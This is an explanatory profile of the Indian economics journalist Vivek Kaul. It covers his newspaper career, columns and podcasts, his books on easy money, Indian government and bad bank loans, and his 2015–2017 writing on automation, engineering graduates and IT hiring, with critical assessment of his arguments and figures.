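# Vivek Kaul: career, books and writing on jobs and technology

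## Who is Vivek Kaul and where has he worked?

Vivek Kaul is an Indian economics journalist and author who works in Mumbai. He held senior positions at the newspapers Daily News and Analysis (DNA) and The Economic Times before going freelance in 2012. Since then he has written columns on the Indian economy, banking, property and personal finance for many publications. His five books are the Easy Money trilogy on the history of money and banking (2013 to 2015), *India's Big Government* (2017) and *Bad Money* (2020), on unpaid loans in Indian banks. By 2017 he was also writing about machines and jobs, and in 2026 he wrote about how artificial intelligence might affect employment in India.

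### Education and newspaper jobs

Kaul grew up in Ranchi, in eastern India, where he took his first degree at St Xavier's College. He then did an MBA at Symbiosis in Pune. He went into journalism after "a few missteps", according to *Vivek Kaul*, a speaker's biography from the Bangalore Literature Festival. The biography is undated, but it mentions *Bad Money* as just finished, which puts it at about 2019 or 2020. It gives no years for his degrees or his first newspaper job.

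His two staff jobs are nearly as hard to date. According to author notes, he worked "at senior positions" with DNA and The Economic Times, but the notes don't give his titles, his years or the order of the jobs. *The impending end of $ as we know it* (2008), an explainer on the dollar that a blog copied from DNA that December, ends with a DNA e-mail address beginning "k_vivek". If the address was his, he was on the staff by the end of 2008.

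Kaul told Sanjitha Rao Chaini of the magazine Business World that he began writing about the financial crisis after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The press was full of terms such as "sub-prime" and "securitization", and he wrote a series of pieces explaining them. He says in Chaini's article, *The choice is between democracy and the gold standard*, that those pieces led him to the longer history of money, and so to his first book.

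Kaul left his job to write the book. An interviewer for Kuvera's *Vivek Kaul* called it "a rather cushy job" but did not name the employer. He started the research on 15 October 2011 and the writing on 2 December, and had a first draft by about 1 July 2012. His contract was for 100,000 words, but the draft ran to 320,000. He cut it to 240,000 and could cut no further, and the publisher proposed three books instead of one. Elsewhere Kaul says he turned freelance in 2012, so he may have begun the research while still employed, or he may date his freelancing from his return to regular journalism.

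### Columns, a newsletter and a podcast

Kaul kept writing for DNA after he left its staff. He signed *All you wanted to know about the DLF-Vadra deal*, which DNA ran on 10 October 2012, as "a writer" (Kaul, 2012). The article is about a property company's dealings, which he had also covered four days earlier for Firstpost, a news website (Kaul, 2012). A DNA byline after 2011 therefore doesn't show that he had a job there.

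The biographies conflict on when Kaul wrote for Firstpost. Bookswagon's *Vivek Kaul*, an online bookshop's author note, says he is "currently" a regular columnist for Firstpost and its business site Firstbiz, and used to write regularly for the portal Rediff. Thuprai's *Vivek Kaul*, from another bookseller, lists both Rediff and Firstpost as past work and gives Equitymaster, an investment-research firm, as his main outlet. Yet the author note in Crossword's *Bad Money*, written for the 2020 book, lists Firstpost among his current columns. He may have gone back, or the publisher may have reused an old line. His Firstpost articles from October and December 2012 show that he was writing for the site by then.

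Amit Varma, host of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, introduced Kaul as an Equitymaster columnist in about 2017, and in February 2019 Kaul mentioned three pieces he had written for the firm that week. He also had a newsletter, Vivek Kaul's Diary, from which the magazine Swarajya reprinted at least one column. Over roughly the same years he wrote for the Bangalore Mirror, a city tabloid, which published a column of his on 26 October 2016.

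Mint, an English-language business daily, came later and is the outlet most closely tied to his name in recent years. *Pramit Bhattacharya*, the Carnegie Endowment's profile of another Mint columnist, counts it among India's leading dailies. Such a paper covers the IT services industry, in which companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys write, test and maintain software and run back-office work, mostly for foreign clients. A bank abroad, for example, might pay one of them to supply the engineers who keep its payment system running. The industry has been so important to the economy that Nagaraj, in *Understanding India's Economic Slowdown*, calls the India of the earlier boom "IT outsourcing-led". It recruits many of its staff straight from college, and Indians call a new graduate in a first job a "fresher".

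Kaul was writing regularly for Mint by 2020, when the author note in *Bad Money* listed it first among the papers carrying his columns. The connection was probably new, since the festival biography from about the same time names the Bangalore Mirror and the Deccan Herald but not Mint. His later work includes *10 Money Lessons From Morgan Housel* (Kaul, 2023), a personal-finance article from 11 December 2023, and a conversation about social-media investment advisers on a Mint podcast, Ningthoukhongjam's *The rise and rise of finfluencers*.

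He also writes Mint's newsletter Easynomics. Tickertape (2023), in a December list of recommended newsletters, names him as its author and says it comes out weekly, on Wednesdays. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Easynomics as a free LiveMint publication with an issue called "The 'Con' in Confidence", and the fund manager Marcellus, in *the con in confidence*, reproduces long extracts from that piece as Kaul's work for Mint. He had used the name before. On his own website he files Bangalore Mirror columns from 2017 under "Easynomics", so the label alone does not mean that a column ran in Mint.

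The 2020 author note also lists the BBC and the Hindi daily Dainik Jagran among his outlets. He was writing every four weeks for the Deccan Herald, a Bengaluru daily, in the winter of 2023–24. Deccan Herald's *Vivek Kaul* shows columns from April 2023 to February 2024, some under the heading "Outside the Eco-Chamber". He was still contributing long essays to the news site Newslaundry in December 2025. His work appears at Basis Point Insight, an opinion site on economics and finance, from 30 April 2026, and his column of 3 June was about AI and entry-level hiring. Basis Point Insight's *The Bureau* also lists Duvvuri Subbarao, a former governor of the Reserve Bank of India, and Michael Patra, a former deputy governor, among its columnists.

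He also hosted *Econ Central*, a weekly podcast on Indian economic news, with Varma. It began with a preview on 12 June 2020 (*Econ Central*, 2020) and ended with its fifteenth episode on 24 September (Varma and Kaul, 2020), though some biographies still say that he "co-hosts" it.

### How he works

On the home page of his website, Kaul promises a "simple, lucid and jargon-free style". His explanation of bad loans in *Non-Performing Assets (NPAs)*, an episode of Varma's podcast The Seen and the Unseen, is typical. He began by roughly defining a non-performing asset as a loan on which the borrower has not paid for 90 days or more. Then he compared different kinds of lending by one bank, the government-owned State Bank of India. About 0.43% of its home loans had gone bad, against 7 to 8% of its lending to large companies and close to 19% of its lending to mid-sized ones. To explain why the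 same bank would lend carefully to households and badly to industry, he used the American economist Thomas Sowell's distinction between having the knowledge to make a decision and having the power to make it. A loan officer may know that a well-connected company is a poor risk but be unable to refuse it a loan.

Kaul constantly borrows from other writers, and he credits them. He told Chaini that he had read some 75 to 80 books on money before he decided to write his own, and that he makes notes in the margins so that he can find passages again. The show notes for each episode of Varma and Kaul's *Econ Central* include a reading list. The list for the farewell episode has 28 entries, from Alice Munro's short stories to work by the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat. His Mint article on Morgan Housel is entirely a guide to Housel's ideas. He can also be critical of writers he draws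 on. He has relied on the historian Yuval Noah Harari in several columns, but his review of Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, listed in Scroll.in's *Stories written by Vivek Kaul*, ran under a line calling the book "recooked".

Kaul often draws on films in his writing. In *Vivek Kaul rebuts Surjit Bhalla*, Kaul (2025) disputes an economist's explanation of India's slowdown and opens with a couplet from a 1972 Hindi film song that says pretence cannot silence truth, because paper flowers have no scent.

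In *An Economics Ramble*, an episode of The Seen and the Unseen recorded on 7 February 2019, Varma introduced Kaul as "India's most prolific economics journalist". Kaul said he wrote 10 or 11 pieces in a good week and five or six in a bad one, and that a thousand words took him about two hours. He could do this because he didn't write most columns from scratch. He had written about eight pieces on that month's government budget. The three for Equitymaster shared one core idea, and he thought of each new one while writing the one before.

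Kaul often reuses material. He uses the same quotation, about the economist Paul Samuelson's repeated prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, in his 2016 Bangalore Mirror column, an essay on Nehru's education policy and a 2021 essay on forecasting. Each time he credits it to "Daniel" Acemoglu, whose first name is Daron. Because of this reuse, ten of his columns may contain only three or four separate arguments.

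That essay, *On Confidence*, which Kaul (2021) put on his website in March 2021, is also the clearest statement of his distrust of bold forecasts. The investor Rakesh Jhunjhunwala had forecast that India would overtake China within 25 years. Kaul took the World Bank's 2019 GDP figures, $2.94 trillion for India and $11.54 trillion for China, and calculated that even if China stopped growing, India would need to grow 5.62% every year for 25 years to catch up. He also recalled that in 2014 the brokerage Karvy had predicted that the Sensex, India's main share index, would reach 100,000 by December 2020. He argued that people who live off the market gain by saying prices will rise, that the media want bold headlines, and that hardly anyone goes back to check the forecasts.

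In "The 'Con' in Confidence", Kaul turned from forecasters to salesmen and sorted them by motive. Some believe in what they sell, and others are fraudsters. Wealth managers, brokers and online influencers are paid to sound certain whatever they think, while politicians may convince themselves a policy is right so that they can push it through. His Indian example is the insurance-linked investment plans that agents sold to middle-class men between 2005 and 2010 by assuring them that their money would double in three years. The buyers lost heavily. Marcellus, which manages money for clients, recommended the piece in full. Kaul has also criticised the firm, in an essay included in Newslaundry's *Vivek Kaul* on what the Financial Times and Marcellus "didn't tell you" about India's middle class.

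In *On Confidence*, Kaul admits that he wrote about gold in 2012 with the same certainty as the enthusiasts he had interviewed as a reporter, one of whom expected $55,000 an ounce. He needed a couple of years to get over the fall in price. From 2013 he confidently predicted a property crash. Prices fell substantially in parts of the country, but there was no general crash, and he blames bankers, builders and politicians for propping up the market. That explanation is convenient for a forecaster who was wrong, but he does concede the error and has changed his practice. He now prefers to warn people off homes they cannot afford.

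Kaul is an interpreter of research and has not claimed to be more. In Newslaundry's *NL Interviews Vivek Kaul* (2013) he discussed not being an economist, although he later noted with some pleasure that someone had called him Twitter's favourite one. A reviewer of the trilogy, in *Ponzi, original illusionist, and the world's ruin*, grouped him with "generalist" journalists who make a difficult subject accessible to lay readers. He is strongest when he does simple arithmetic on published figures, which a reader can redo in a minute. He is weaker when he has to take a finding from someone else's book. *On Confidence* centres on Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts and their 27,450 predictions. Kaul takes the study from Dan Gardner's *Future Babble* and mistakenly introduces Tetlock, a psychologist, as an economist. The error doesn't affect the argument, but Tetlock's own work is a better source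 for a reader who wants to rely on the finding.

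## What do his books argue?

Most of Kaul's five books are about banks and governments that hand out money carelessly, and about the savers and taxpayers who end up paying for it.

| Book | First publisher and date |
|---|---|
| *Easy Money: Evolution of Money from Robinson Crusoe to the First World War* | SAGE, 2013 |
| *Easy Money: Evolution of the Global Financial System to the Great Bubble Burst* | SAGE, 2014 |
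| *Easy Money: The Greatest Ponzi Scheme Ever* (the subtitle continues: *and How It Is Set to Destroy the Global Financial System*) | SAGE, March 2015 |
| *India's Big Government: The Intrusive State and How It Is Hurting Us* | Equitymaster, January 2017 |
| *Bad Money: Inside the NPA Mess and How It Threatens the Indian Banking System* | HarperCollins India, 2020 |

HarperCollins reissued the *Easy Money* trilogy in May 2018 with a milder title for the last volume. On his page for the reissue, Kaul uses "Threatens to Destroy" instead of "Is Set to Destroy". *Bad Money* seems to be his latest book. In April 2024 his website still said he had written five books, and there is no sign of a sixth since.

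### The Easy Money trilogy

Kaul told Kuvera in 2018 that he uses "easy money" to describe governments printing a lot of money and wrecking the financial system. In his books, the phrase also covers the cheap and plentiful credit that central banks encourage and commercial banks provide.

Volume one starts with what people used as money before coins and notes. Salt, rice, dried cod, cowrie shells, cattle and even slaves served as money somewhere, and tobacco was money in the United States for longer than gold was. Kaul argues that gold rose because these alternatives had drawbacks and because having many kinds of money at once was a nuisance. Rulers then learned to put less metal in each coin and spend the difference. Paper money made this easier. Kublai Khan's government issued it in China, where the supply grew 140-fold between 1275 and 1330.

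*Easy Reading on Easy Money*, a review from Value Research, for which Kaul also wrote, compares China's increase in money with a 1,600-fold increase in India over 55 years and treats the two as the same trick. But India's money grew by about 14% a year, against 9% in China, and the rupee has survived. A growing economy that does more of its business in cash and bank deposits needs more money, so the quantity alone doesn't show that a collapse is coming.

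The second volume runs from the First World War to the dotcom crash of 2000. It opens in the 1920s, when the heads of the American and British central banks cut interest rates to give the stock market what one of them called a "coup de whiskey". According to DNA's *Book Review*, Kaul argues that credit then dried up in one part of the economy, the trouble spread, and the Great Depression followed. He uses this to explain why central banks were so quick to flood the world with money in 2008. The volume also covers how the dollar replaced the pound as the world's main currency, helped by an American deal with Saudi Arabia's ruling family. Because other countries want dollars, the United States can create far more of its own money than they can of theirs.

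Kaul uses these strands in volume three to explain the 2008 crisis. After the dotcom crash and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Alan Greenspan, head of the US Federal Reserve, cut interest rates to prevent a recession. People who had been speculating in shares turned to houses. The Hindu's *How the sub-prime crisis unfolded* (2015) describes China's role in Kaul's account. Americans borrowed to buy Chinese goods, and China invested the dollars it earned in American securities. That kept American interest rates low, which encouraged more borrowing and more imports. Many households were also borrowing because their incomes weren't rising.

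Lenders loosened their terms to keep the boom going. They offered "liar loans", for which borrowers didn't have to prove their income, and lent to people with poor credit records. Household debt reached 140% of household income. Wall Street firms packaged the mortgages into securities and speculated in derivatives, contracts whose value depended on whether the loans were repaid. House prices began to fall in 2007, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and governments rescued many other large firms.

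The banks had little capital to absorb the losses. According to DNA's review of the third volume, Kaul put real capital at most banks at under 5% of their assets. A bank with $5 of its own money behind every $100 of assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than 5% of their value. Kaul wanted banks to hold more capital and governments to break up any that were too big to fail. He compared bank failures to forest fires, where small fires clear the dry wood that would otherwise feed a big one.

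The book clearly synthesizes other people's research, but easy money explains less of the crisis than the title suggests. If Chinese saving was holding down American interest rates, Greenspan had less control over mortgage rates than Kaul's emphasis on him implies. Private firms also made the worst loans and their regulators did not stop them, so poor supervision deserves a good share of the blame.

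### What he expected after 2008

Kaul saw easy money as both the cause of the crisis and the official response to it, as The Seen and the Unseen noted when he discussed the trilogy there. Central banks created new money, about $7 trillion to $8 trillion by one estimate he used, to lower interest rates so that people would borrow and spend. He argued that people already had too much debt to want more. Instead, financial firms borrowed the cheap money and bought shares and other assets around the world, which started new bubbles.

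Kaul expected another crisis to follow. "Money printing has never really ended well", he said in *The Complications of Easy Money*, an interview on his website. In the epilogue to volume three, he identified China's slowdown as the next big wave, according to *Ponzi, original illusionist, and the world's ruin*.

The financial system has survived. China did slow down and devalued the yuan in August 2015, but no second global crisis followed. When the pandemic struck, central banks created money again, on a larger scale. The Federal Reserve's balance sheet, which shows how much it has bought and lent, doubled in little more than a year, and by Prospect's figures had grown by 800% since 2007. Inflation jumped in 2021 and 2022, but shortages and heavy government spending contributed to that as well as new money.

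Kaul's argument about the weak recovery has better support. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff also thinks that central banks can do little once interest rates are near zero. But his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Kaul's. Rogoff (2022) argues that the Federal Reserve's policy after the crisis was "not inflationary enough".

The claim about asset prices also has some support. A Reserve Bank of India review of *The Price of Time*, financial historian Edward Chancellor's book on interest rates, lists slower growth, more debt, greater inequality and more volatile asset prices among the changes after 2008. Perhaps the best version of Kaul's case comes from Thomas Hoenig, who voted against the Federal Reserve's policy in 2010. According to the Lowy Institute, Hoenig worried less about inflation than about so much money making lenders careless, which can happen without the whole system collapsing.

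By 2018 Kaul was giving a milder warning. "Good times do end", he told Kuvera, and he noted that people who began investing after 2008 had never been through a long fall in share prices. He gave no date, which makes the warning hard to prove wrong but also of little use as a forecast. He wrote about bubbles again in 2026, when he discussed spending on AI.

### The Hindu's comparison with Niall Ferguson

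Kaul's website quotes The Hindu as placing him "in the same league as a Niall Ferguson or a Peter Bernstein", who both wrote popular histories of finance. The quote comes from a review of volume one by Nupur Pavan Bang, a researcher at the Indian School of Business, which the newspaper ran on 26 November 2013. Bang (2013) wrote "I would take the liberty", which Kaul changed to "[We] would take the liberty". The square brackets mark the change, but it makes one reviewer's opinion sound like the newspaper's.

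Bang, a consistent admirer, reviewed *Bad Money* for the Business Standard in 2020 and interviewed Kaul for a risk managers' association in 2021. Some of the trilogy's other favourable reviews came from publications with ties to Kaul or his publisher. One appeared in DNA, his former employer. Sahi's *Book Review* (2014) discussed volume one in Vision, an academic journal from SAGE, which had also published the book. *Ponzi, original illusionist, and the world's ruin* was more detached. It recommended all three books but found the third the densest, and it called for Kaul to ask whether crises come from faults "in" the financial system or are part "of" its nature. Kaul blames particular policies, so he mostly assumes that better ones would be enough.

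### *India's Big Government*

Kaul's complaint about "big government" is that it does things it shouldn't do and neglects the things it should, not that it has too many officials. He quotes a pay commission's figures showing that India has 139 central government employees for every 100,000 people, while the United States has 668 federal employees. The comparison leaves out India's state governments, which employ most of the country's teachers and police. He also thinks the government confuses paying for a service with providing it. It can pay for a poor child's schooling, for example, without running the school.

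The Wire's *India's Government Is Hurting Its Economy* gives education as one of Kaul's examples. The state concentrated on colleges because it wanted trained staff for its own companies, and primary schools suffered. Many young Indians now look for work while still struggling with reading and arithmetic. Banking is another example. Politicians made government-owned banks lend to well-connected businessmen who then couldn't repay, and companies with that much debt don't invest.

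The 13 themed chapters also cover land, property and labour. Kaul argues that the economy creates too few jobs for its young population, and he discussed employment and labour reform in Newslaundry's *NL Interviews* in June 2017. In his account, poor schooling and low investment both contribute to the jobs problem, so changing labour law would address only part of it.

The Wire's reviewer, Ruben Dieckhoff, worked for a German foundation that promotes free markets and was sympathetic. He found the 700 pages engaging but wanted a chapter on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, which he considered one of the state's biggest intrusions. The ending also disappointed him. In it, an unnamed government economist tells Kaul that big reforms only happen in a crisis, so India seems to need a crisis in order to avoid one. The publisher, Equitymaster, warns of the government's "growing size"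 on its sales page for *India's Big Government*, but that is not Kaul's main point.

### How Indian banks came to hold so many bad loans

*Bad Money* expands the earlier book's banking case to 339 pages. Kaul compares its structure to a Quentin Tarantino film, with flashbacks to episodes such as the nationalisation of the big banks in 1969. The main story starts in the boom of 2004 to 2006, when the economy grew by about 9% a year and people said India would be the next China. Companies planned power stations, roads and steel plants, and banks lent freely for them.

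Kaul explains this with the American economist Hyman Minsky's theory that good times make borrowers and lenders reckless. The Reserve Bank of India's *Operations and Performance of Commercial Banks* gives a similar account. It traces the damage to a credit boom from 2006 to 2011, when lending grew by over 20% a year on average, and also cites careless checks on borrowers, project delays and the lack of a strong bankruptcy law until 2016.

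The global crisis should have slowed the lending, but the government wanted growth and pushed its banks to keep lending. Kaul told Scroll.in that this helped the economy for about three years. Then projects stalled because they lacked permits or coal, interest rates rose, and from 2011 many large borrowers couldn't repay their loans.

To avoid classing such loans as non-performing assets (NPAs), banks "restructured" them by giving the borrower more time or waiving interest, or "evergreened" them by lending new money to pay what was due on the old loans.

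Suppose a company owes a bank ₹100 crore (a crore is 10 million) at 10% interest and can't pay. The bank lends it another ₹10 crore to pay the first year's interest, which raises the debt to ₹110 crore. If the bank also lends it the interest for the next two years, the debt reaches ₹133.1 crore. The company has paid nothing from its own funds, yet the bank has reported ₹33.1 crore of interest income and a healthy loan. If the company then fails, the bank has a third more debt to write off.

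Bankers had good reasons to put off admitting that loans were bad. Kaul explains in *Raghuram Rajan tried to find bad loans*, an extract from the book, that a bank has to set aside part of its profit once it admits that a loan is bad. On a bad loan of ₹1,000 crore, it sets aside ₹150 crore in the first year and the other ₹850 crore over the next three. If it hides the problem for four years, the whole ₹1,000 crore comes out of a single year's profit, or out of its capital, but by then the chief executive has probably left. Depositors didn't press the banks to admit their losses either, because they trusted the government to stand behind its banks. Three successive heads of the State Bank of India announced that the worst was over.

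The Reserve Bank tolerated all this, partly because waiting had worked before. In the early 1990s about 25% of loans at state-owned banks were bad. New lending grew so fast over the following years that the share fell to about 3%. By 2011 the banks were much bigger, and they couldn't outgrow the problem again.

Separate evidence from the annual Economic Survey (Government of India, 2021) indicates that struggling companies were getting a rising share of new credit. The quarter of firms least able to cover their interest from their profits received 20% of new loans in 2007–08 and 43% in 2014–15.

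### The clean-up and the bill

Raghuram Rajan, who became governor of the Reserve Bank of India in 2013, had inspectors examine the banks' books in July 2015 in what he called an Asset Quality Review. He later said they found at least two or three times what he had expected. The Reserve Bank's official series, *Gross and Net NPAs of Scheduled Commercial Banks*, shows that bad loans at state-owned banks rose from 5.0% of their lending in March 2015 to 9.3% in March 2016. Bad loans across all banks peaked in March 2018 at ₹10,39,679 crore (about ₹10.4 trillion), or 11.2% of lending. At state-owned banks, the share was 14.6%. The 2018 figures were provisional, and Kaul uses a slightly lower total of ₹10,36,187 crore.

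India's Ministry of Finance told parliament in *Panels to Control NPAs* (2018) that reported bad loans rose after 2015 primarily because banks admitted to loans that had already gone bad. It blamed the bad loans themselves on aggressive lending, an economic slowdown and, in some cases, fraud and corruption. Kaul puts more weight on favours between politicians and businessmen, but he said in a webinar, summarised in ICFAI's *An evening with Vivek Kaul*, that such favours are hard to prove and that exuberance, incompetence and corruption are hard to tell apart.

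Taxpayers covered much of the loss. In October 2017 the government announced a ₹2.1 trillion plan to put new capital into its banks. It paid in ₹881 billion that financial year, slightly more than the ₹854 billion those banks lost. Kaul's title refers to this money, which the country could have used for something else. He also warned that a proposed law might make depositors share the losses of a failing bank.

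Kaul's main remedy is to cut the government's stake in its banks to 33%, according to Singh's *Vivek Kaul looks at Bad Money*. He also wants another review of loan quality, this time including non-bank lenders and mutual funds. Until the government reduces its stake, he would limit the smaller state-owned banks to household lending, where they do nearly as well as private banks.

### Reviews of *Bad Money* and what has happened since

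Reviewers mostly liked the book. Chandramouli (2020) called it "brave and brilliant" in the review *Bad Money and Worse!* Bang (2020) recommended it to anyone with a loan, but thought its many numbers and graphs slowed it down and its narrow subject might put off some readers.

The most useful criticism came from the economist Madan Sabnavis (2021). In *Bad Money review*, he enjoyed the storytelling but thought Kaul was too harsh on state-owned banks and gave private ones too little attention. Kaul's case for privatisation rests partly on the idea that private bankers lose their jobs when they fail. Sabnavis replied that the heads of state-owned banks may face investigation for the rest of their lives, while private bankers often only have to resign. His point is fair, and it gained force from the rescue of Yes Bank, a large private lender, which the State Bank of India led in March 2020,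 a few months before most of the reviews came out.

Kaul expected the pandemic to bring a new wave of defaults. Bang (2021), in *Perspectives on the Banking Dilemma in India*, cites a similar Reserve Bank of India projection that bad loans could reach 13.5% of lending by September 2021. That didn't happen. The Reserve Bank's *Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that bad loans were 1.8% of lending in March 2026, the lowest in decades, and projects 1.9% by March 2028 if the economy develops as forecast. The Week (2026) wrote that the banking system had "never looked stronger on paper".

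In the 2021 interview, Kaul gave one good reason to be careful with such figures. After four years, a bank can write off a bad loan and drop it from the total, even if it never recovers the money. The Reserve Bank says that write-offs were still high relative to bad loans in 2025–26. But the share of loans newly going bad also fell steadily over four years, to 1.2%, so write-offs don't explain all of the improvement. Evergreening hasn't gone away either. Magzter's *Banks Using Innovative Ways to Evergreen Loans* reports that the Reserve Bank's governor was still warning banks about it in May 2023. In one of the newer methods, two lenders bought each other's doubtful loans.

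Kaul also predicted that the market would privatise Indian banking even if no government dared to. State-owned banks' share of loans fell from about 75% in 2011 to 57% ten years later. In 2020 he guessed that private banks would almost catch up within a decade. The decade isn't over, but the trend has turned against him for now, with state-owned banks increasing their lending faster than private ones in 2025–26.

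## How did he come to write about jobs and technology?

Kaul doesn't explain in his columns why he took up automation. Their dates and contents suggest that he came to the subject through his writing on India's shortage of jobs, which he had begun by 2015. In 2017, during a scare over layoffs in the IT services industry, he wrote at least five columns on robots and work.

### Harari and machines that think

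Equitymaster ran the first of the five pieces on 25 January 2017. Kaul (2017) mentions in *Why Robots Are Not Going to Screw Humans* that he had covered the subject "a few months back" in a weekly letter, so he had started by late 2016. He began with recent headlines. Adidas was using robots to bring some shoemaking back to Germany, and the Indian textile company Raymond planned to replace 10,000 of its 30,000 workers. The president of the World Bank had said that automation threatened 69% of jobs in India.

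People had feared machines since the Industrial Revolution, but new jobs had always appeared. Kaul used Harari's book *Homo Deus* to explain why this time might be different. Earlier machines replaced physical labour, so workers moved to jobs that needed some thought. If algorithms also become better than people at remembering, analysing and recognising patterns, those workers may have no other jobs to move to.

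Kaul found Harari's argument "pretty convincing, if seen in isolation" but argued against it. The world had about 1.6 million industrial robots and 320 million industrial workers. South Korea had 437 robots for every 10,000 employees, but China had only 14. Populations were shrinking in Japan and parts of the West, where robots could make up for missing workers. He also expected voters to press governments to protect jobs. The robot count is a weak reply to Harari, whose point was about software, because it leaves out programs such as those that check invoices.

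Kaul's other reply relied on Say's law, the economic principle that supply creates its own demand. He took it to mean that robot-run companies would fail, because people without wages couldn't buy their products. But in the version he quotes, from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the price of every product becomes somebody's wages, interest, profit or rent. If robots do the work, the robots' owners get more of that money. Kaul would have to show that the owners would spend less of it than the workers did.

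### "Robots Don't Take Toilet Breaks"

In 2017, about a million Indians were joining the workforce every month, and officials were blaming businesses for not investing in industries that need many workers. Kaul answered on 3 October, in *Robots Don't Take Toilet Breaks*, that machines were cheaper than workers.

His figures came from Nikhil Gupta and Madhurima Chowdhury of the brokerage Motilal Oswal, who used the government's Annual Survey of Industries. Over the 35 years to 2014–15, the value added by Indian industry grew 8% a year and the capital it used grew 14%, but employment grew only 1.9%. At those rates, value added rises about 15-fold in 35 years while employment doesn't quite double. Between the early 1980s and 2014–15, the average factory went from 80 employees to about 60, while its capital rose from under ₹5 million to over ₹100 million.

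The analysts also divided the cost of a unit of labour by the cost of a unit of capital. The ratio for 2014–15 was above 2.5, because labour had become more expensive while the cost of capital had hardly changed. Kaul concluded that a company wanting to expand would find it much cheaper to install machines than to hire people. But he doesn't define the units, and the ratio doesn't account for how much each unit produces. If a unit of labour costs ₹250 and a unit of capital ₹100, hiring still makes sense when the labour produces three times as much. The rise in labour costs is better evidence for his argument than the ratio.

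Kaul used "robots" to mean any machinery, so an ordinary power loom would count. The column therefore has little to do with Harari's thinking machines. It is also about formal factories, which employed around 14 million people, about a fifth of India's manufacturing workers.

Kaul's second explanation was labour law. He quoted the economists Jagdish Bhagwati and Arvind Panagariya, who found that legal costs rise when a firm reaches seven, ten, 20, 50 and 100 workers. A workshop that uses electric power must register under the Factories Act once it has ten workers, which gives an owner with nine a reason not to hire another. In January 2016, Kaul had already quoted an estimate that 92% of garment makers had fewer than eight employees. This matters for jobs because, by one official estimate, money invested in clothing creates nearly 30 times as many jobs as the same money invested in steel.

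To show how small Indian firms are, Kaul says that about 85% of India's manufacturers have fewer than 50 workers, compared with 25% of China's. He has probably misread his chart. Its title describes the distribution of the manufacturing workforce, so the percentages are more likely shares of workers than of firms. Either way, small firms account for a much larger share of manufacturing in India than in China.

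India's labour secretary had pointed out that eight states had already made hiring and firing easier, yet companies there weren't investing in labour-intensive industries. Kaul replied that the states had amended only one of many laws. His point is fair, but if machines are as cheap as he says, simpler laws would not bring back all the missing jobs.

### The two Bangalore Mirror columns

In *The Rise of the Robots* (5 July 2017), Kaul discussed a letter in which Vishal Sikka, then head of Infosys, wrote that automation had "released" about 11,000 full-time employees' worth of effort in a year. Kaul called the word a euphemism and said that automation would destroy many jobs, a gloomier view than he had taken in January.

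He repeated the Harari passage and then asked who would buy what robot-run companies sell. He told a story about the American union leader Walter Reuther, who was touring an automated Ford factory when someone asked how he would collect union dues from the robots. Reuther asked how Ford would get the robots to buy its cars. Kaul also drew on *The Retreat of Western Liberalism*, in which the journalist Edward Luce compares technology companies to a farmer eating his seed corn, because they too are using up their future income. Kaul ended by saying nobody seemed to have an answer. He returned to the problem in 2026.

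In February, Kaul had written in favour of a partial answer, Bill Gates's idea of taxing robots. If a robot replaces a factory worker, the government loses the worker's income tax and some of the tax on what the worker used to buy. Gates wanted to tax the robot's owner at a similar level and use the money to help move people into work such as caring for the elderly or teaching smaller classes. Kaul recognised that retraining is hard, that governments often don't do the right thing, and that companies would look for loopholes.

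After the 5 July column, a reader asked when robots would take over people's jobs. Kaul (2017) replied on 12 July, in *Who Will Survive the Coming Jobs Crisis?*, "I wish I knew". But he expected India's big IT companies to hire fewer new people, and thought it "highly unlikely" that they would fire people en masse.

Part of his reasoning came from *The Limits of the Market* by the economist Paul De Grauwe, who explains why companies are slow to adopt new technology. Workers resist it because it makes some of their knowledge worthless, and companies have to scrap old equipment, close factories and sack people. Kaul added that in India, local politicians and the media would probably get involved in any mass sacking, and the company would get a lot of bad press. Recruiting fewer freshers causes much less trouble, since nobody loses a job.

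He thought this was already happening. Starting pay at IT companies had been roughly flat for years, and he guessed that a trainee engineer could earn more by owning and driving an Uber or Ola taxi. Colleges in several states also couldn't fill their engineering courses.

Most of Kaul's other examples came from Luce. Facebook had paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, or $345 million for each of its 55 employees. Luce also thought barbers and nail-salon workers would be among the safest, while "remote intelligence" threatened some surgeons and architects. That phrase seems to cover both software and people working remotely. Kaul doesn't separate the two, although India's IT services industry makes its money from remote work.

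### Too many engineers

Flat pay and empty classrooms fit Kaul's forecast, but a surplus of engineers alone, his earlier explanation, could also account for them. *Dear parents, the engineering bubble has burst* (Kaul, 2015) reported that the number of engineering graduates had risen from 300,000 in 2004–05 to 1.5 million in 2014–15, while net hiring in IT had stayed at 250,000 a year for five years.

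That Bangalore Mirror column, from 5 August 2015, seems to be his earliest to connect the surplus with automation. He quoted Akhilesh Tilotia, an analyst at the brokerage Kotak, who said that IT companies were planning to automate parts of their services and that new recruits did the work easiest to automate. The column contained most of the 2017 forecast, but Kaul had not yet explained why companies would avoid firing existing staff.

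A year later Kaul wrote a column about unfilled places at engineering colleges, with a title adapted from a Hindi film song about a father's ambitions for his son. About 51,000 of the 135,000 places in the state of Maharashtra were vacant that year. Across India, 844,328 had been vacant in 2014–15. He blamed politicians who had opened colleges on cheap government land, partly to use undeclared money. IT companies benefited because they had so many graduates to choose from that they didn't have to raise starting pay.

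Starting pay has stayed flat since. Business Today (2026) puts it at ₹316,000 a year in 2007 and ₹336,000 in 2026, and reports that the supply of engineering graduates grew seven- or eightfold. Pay was flat long before companies had today's AI, so it is weak evidence about the effects of automation.

Kaul was more hopeful about factories at first. In November 2015 he accepted that robots would limit the number of factory jobs created by Make in India, the government's manufacturing programme, but he expected new work in services. The car industry was said to support seven jobs outside the factory for every one inside. A car executive had also said that hired drivers drive every third car bought in India, and Kaul used this to calculate that one year's sales of 2.6 million cars had created 850,000 driving jobs. That figure is too high, because many buyers were replacing an old car and would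 have kept the same driver. By January 2017 he was listing driverless cars among the threats to jobs.

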